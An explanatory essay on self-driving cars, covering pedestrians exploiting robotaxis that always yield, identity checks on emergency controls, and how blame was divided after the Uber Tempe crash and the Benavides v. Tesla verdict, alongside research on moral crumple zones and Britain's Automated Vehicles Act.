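Ordinary pedestrians might also take advantage of cars that reliably yield. Suppose someone thinks being hit would be a million times worse than waiting 20 seconds to cross. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below one in a million. This person would wait if human drivers failed to stop once in 100,000 times, but would step out in front of robotaxis that failed only once in ten million times. On a busy street, a steady flow of such people could keep a car from moving at all.

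That calculation shows why pedestrians might be tempted to step in front of a driverless car, but not whether they do. They may not notice that the car has no driver, may distrust its sensors, or may wait out of courtesy. The car also can't always stop in time. At 50 km/h, it travels about 7 metres if its response takes half a second, then needs about 12 metres to brake hard, so anyone who steps out 10 metres ahead is still in danger. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare how often people at the same crossing step in front of driverless and human-driven cars at similar speeds and distances.

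### Should the car check who is asking?

A control that lets a firefighter or a frightened rider stop a car also lets an attacker stop it. A company can make the car respond at once, or have it check first that the person is allowed to give the command. The check protects riders from impostors but delays anyone with a real emergency.

Suppose a share *g* of the people who use a control have a good reason. Checking identity costs each of them *D* in harm from the delay, while obeying an impostor costs *M*. If the check worked perfectly, acting at once would be better only when

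g × D > (1 − g) × M, which gives g > M / (M + D)

If an impostor does ten times as much harm as the delay, the company should skip the check only when more than 91 per cent of uses are genuine. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. Real checks also turn away some genuine users, for instance when smoke hides a badge from the camera, which strengthens the case for skipping the check. But criminals may learn about a control that works for anyone, so the genuine share, *g*, could fall after the company introduces it.

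The right answer therefore depends on what the control does. An unnecessary stop usually wastes a few minutes, but a stranger who can drive the car could steal it or hit someone, and a false order to clear an area could disrupt dozens of trips. Tesla's procedures roughly follow this pattern. Anyone who can open a Cybercab's door can keep it from moving, but driving it requires a uniform and a badge, and closing an area requires a badge number. The last check is fairly weak, because a badge number given over the phone proves little unless Tesla confirms it with the agency.

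A company can also have the car stop immediately when told to, then connect to a remote agent, who checks the cameras and lets the car continue if nothing is wrong. This would suit a false alarm by a rider. It would be less useful if an attacker were outside the car, because even a short stop would put the rider in danger. It also depends on an agent being free.

Traffic stops show how hard it is to protect riders and help emergency workers with the same design. A Model Y robotaxi pulls over for flashing lights and a siren, which a criminal could imitate. It automatically unlocks its passenger doors only if it is empty, but it rolls down both front windows even with a rider inside, so that the officer can talk to Tesla. An impostor might then be able to reach in and open a door from the inside, which is what Tesla's Cybercab guide tells firefighters to do when the outside button fails.

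Tesla could keep the windows closed until a representative has seen the officer through the cameras, and the two could talk through outside speakers like the Cybercab's. This would mainly delay routine traffic stops, because the Model Y already unlocks all its doors when it detects a serious collision.

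## Who is held responsible when the operator had little chance to prevent the harm?

When an automated machine hurts someone, the operator is usually the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, an operator who had limited control over it often takes blame that belongs elsewhere. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without companies planning it.

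One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators judged it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

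Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and the press coverage of them, so it shows that operators can be blamed in this way but not how often they are. Testing the idea on a particular crash means asking whether the operator could have prevented the harm, and whether others who could have prevented it escaped blame.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

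On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Uber expected the employee at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds.

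| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, then expects it to stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
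| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off emergency braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The software tracked Herzberg throughout but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

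#### Why the car didn't brake

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to act, but the car gave the operator no signal that it was waiting. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

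The car covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds and hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared for that whole distance, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph. This is a best case, because the software limited how quickly braking could increase.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that a standard XC90 would avoid a dummy or slow down significantly. After the crash,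 Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's system on.

#### What the operator and her supervisors did

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards where she had put it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed otherwise.

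According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. Test drivers on Californian roads took over faster than that on average. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone could be expected to respond instantly. Vasquez had only about a second after she looked up, but would have had longer if she had been watching the road.

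Uber had made it less likely that Vasquez, the operator, would watch the road. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second employee in each car, partly to run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who had received a performance award in late 2017. Uber also had no dedicated safety manager.

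#### Who was blamed

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against their complacency. The other factors it cited were Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The agency investigates causes and does not decide legal liability.

The criminal case was only against Vasquez, the backup driver. An Arizona prosecutor said in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

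Elish's description fits the outcome better than it fits the operator's situation. Engineers and managers had removed several protections, but only Vasquez, the nearest human, got a criminal record. However, she could probably have prevented the death by doing her job, and streaming a show goes well beyond letting one's mind wander. She bore a real share of the responsibility, though others did too.

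### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The couple who owned it were standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

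Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla, arguing that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault because he was distracted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). The company also said that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

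On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver mainly to blame. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla must pay $19.5 million in compensation to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence more than supported it.

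Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and several groups have filed arguments supporting the company. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), Washington Legal Foundation objects to $200 million in punitive damages when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages punish a company's own conduct, and if that was bad enough, a driver's recklessness doesn't excuse it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026), business groups also oppose any duty to fit safety features that are not standard.

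Three states want the court to throw out the verdict against Tesla, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court based that limit on the $42.6 million in compensation that Tesla owes, the total would fall from about $243 million to $170 million. The plaintiffs defended the full verdict in September 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*), and on 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

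If the verdict stands, it will count against Elish's claim, because the jury held the manufacturer partly responsible even though McGee had ample opportunity to prevent the crash by looking up or lifting his foot. The jury could do so because a civil jury can divide fault, whereas the prosecutors in Arizona had to decide separately whether to charge each party.

### How people divide blame in experiments

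Psychologists can describe slightly different crashes to many people and see what changes their judgement. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver controlled the car and the second could intervene, and each could be a person or a machine.

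In some of the stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver steered into the pedestrian. Only the second driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Both had made a mistake, and when one was a person and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less.

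People will blame a machine, but they blame it less when a human has also made a mistake. This matters most for Level 2 cars. The driver is always supposed to be watching, so almost any automation failure that ends in a crash also looks like the driver's failure.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* tested whether people make allowances for how hard it is to supervise a car. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. This is the strongest experimental support for Elish's argument.

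Other experiments have found that people judge machines more harshly. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Matija Franklin and colleagues, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes, even in situations that were harder for the car. But it compared self-driving cars with human drivers, so there was no operator to share the blame. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Peng Liu and Yong Du, 2022) described cars in which a human and the automation shared control. Participants judged a crash more severely when the automation caused it than when the human did.

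These results are compatible if people blame the machine less when the operator has made a clear mistake. All of them come from people who read short descriptions and did not face a victim or hear lawyers explain how attention fades. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient on faulty automation. The jury in Miami did assign the driver the larger share of the blame, but it was not lenient on the manufacturer, which it ordered to pay $243 million.

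### Meaningful human control

Elish describes how blame goes to the wrong person, but designers and courts also need a way to identify who is responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for saying that people are really in control of a machine.

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
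- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to be operating the controls. An emergency brake that reliably stops for pedestrians can satisfy the tracking condition even when nobody is watching, while a car with an exhausted supervisor may not.

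The Uber car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had an overwhelming reason not to hit a pedestrian, but the software could not respond to that reason while it kept misclassifying Herzberg. Even after it predicted a collision, it withheld braking that could have reduced the harm.

The tracing condition is harder to apply. Vasquez had three weeks of training, had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and had accepted the job of preventing crashes. The engineers understood the one-second delay much better than an operator could, and the managers knew they had removed the second employee. But with no safety manager or formal safety plan, nobody clearly had the job of working out the combined effect of these decisions. On a strict reading, no one at Uber met the condition for the system as a whole.

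#### Objections

Critics find the conditions vague, and the delay in braking is an example of the problem. Uber introduced the delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, which is also a human reason. Unnecessary braking can be dangerous, and other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind 25 times in 18 months, although the NTSB doesn't say how many of those crashes followed sudden braking. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each reason, but the tracking condition doesn't specify who should decide or how.

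Tracing can also recreate the problem it is meant to solve, because if one responsible person is enough, a company could train an operator thoroughly, get a signature and blame that operator after a crash. In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) guard against this by adding that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. This is similar to the rule that people should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.

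There is no accepted way to measure either condition. An engineer can measure how often a car brakes for pedestrians, but not how well it responds to moral reasons in general. A manager's understanding is also hard to test before something goes wrong. The simulator experiment with the motorcycle, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, is an early attempt to connect the idea to what drivers do and feel. For now, the conditions are more useful as questions for designers and investigators than as a pass-or-fail standard for cars.

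### The British answer

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance when responsibility moves from the person to the company in vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. While such a vehicle drives itself, a person in a position to take control, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is accountable to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and ensuring children wear seat belts.

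The immunity can end after a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand. The car must give the user enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with the situation if the user doesn't respond. Once that period ends, the user has a driver's legal duties again, even if they haven't touched the wheel. The Act leaves the length of the period to later rules, so how fair it is to a driver who is slow to respond will depend on the evidence regulators use to set it.

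Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for harm that an insured car causes while driving itself, so victims don't have to wait for anyone to settle who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify certain safety information, with heavier penalties if this leads to death or serious injury. In 2025 the government said it expected the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

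The British law would not have given Vasquez or McGee immunity, because Vasquez was supervising a prototype and McGee was using driver assistance. According to the NTSB, a human driver is always responsible for detecting and responding to hazards when using features at Level 2 or below. The Act does address one of the plaintiffs' complaints about Tesla, since it prohibits marketing that is likely to make people think an ordinary assisted car can drive itself.

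### The case for holding drivers liable

There is a good argument for keeping Level 2 drivers responsible even though they supervise badly. These cars miss hazards that only the driver can catch, and drivers who expected the manufacturer to take the blame would have one less reason to look up from their phones. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports a related argument from a manufacturers' association, which says the Benavides verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

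Liability also affects manufacturers, who decide how closely a car monitors its driver. In Curley (2026), *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products. Its members earn their living from such cases, but arithmetic supports their argument. Suppose better driver monitoring would cost a carmaker $200 million and prevent $400 million in harm. If drivers pay for all the harm, the carmaker saves nothing by installing it. If the carmaker pays 33 per cent, it saves $132 million, which is less than the cost. The system pays for itself only if the carmaker's share exceeds 50 per cent. Punitive damages can make up the difference, though companies can't easily predict them. A regulator could instead require the monitoring.

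A careless driver can still lose a licence or face prosecution even if the manufacturer pays most of the compensation. Punishment may not keep drivers attentive, though. Vasquez risked her job every time she looked at her phone, but she had little reason to think anyone would check. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. This gave operators an immediate reason to look up, whereas Vasquez was convicted more than five years after the crash.
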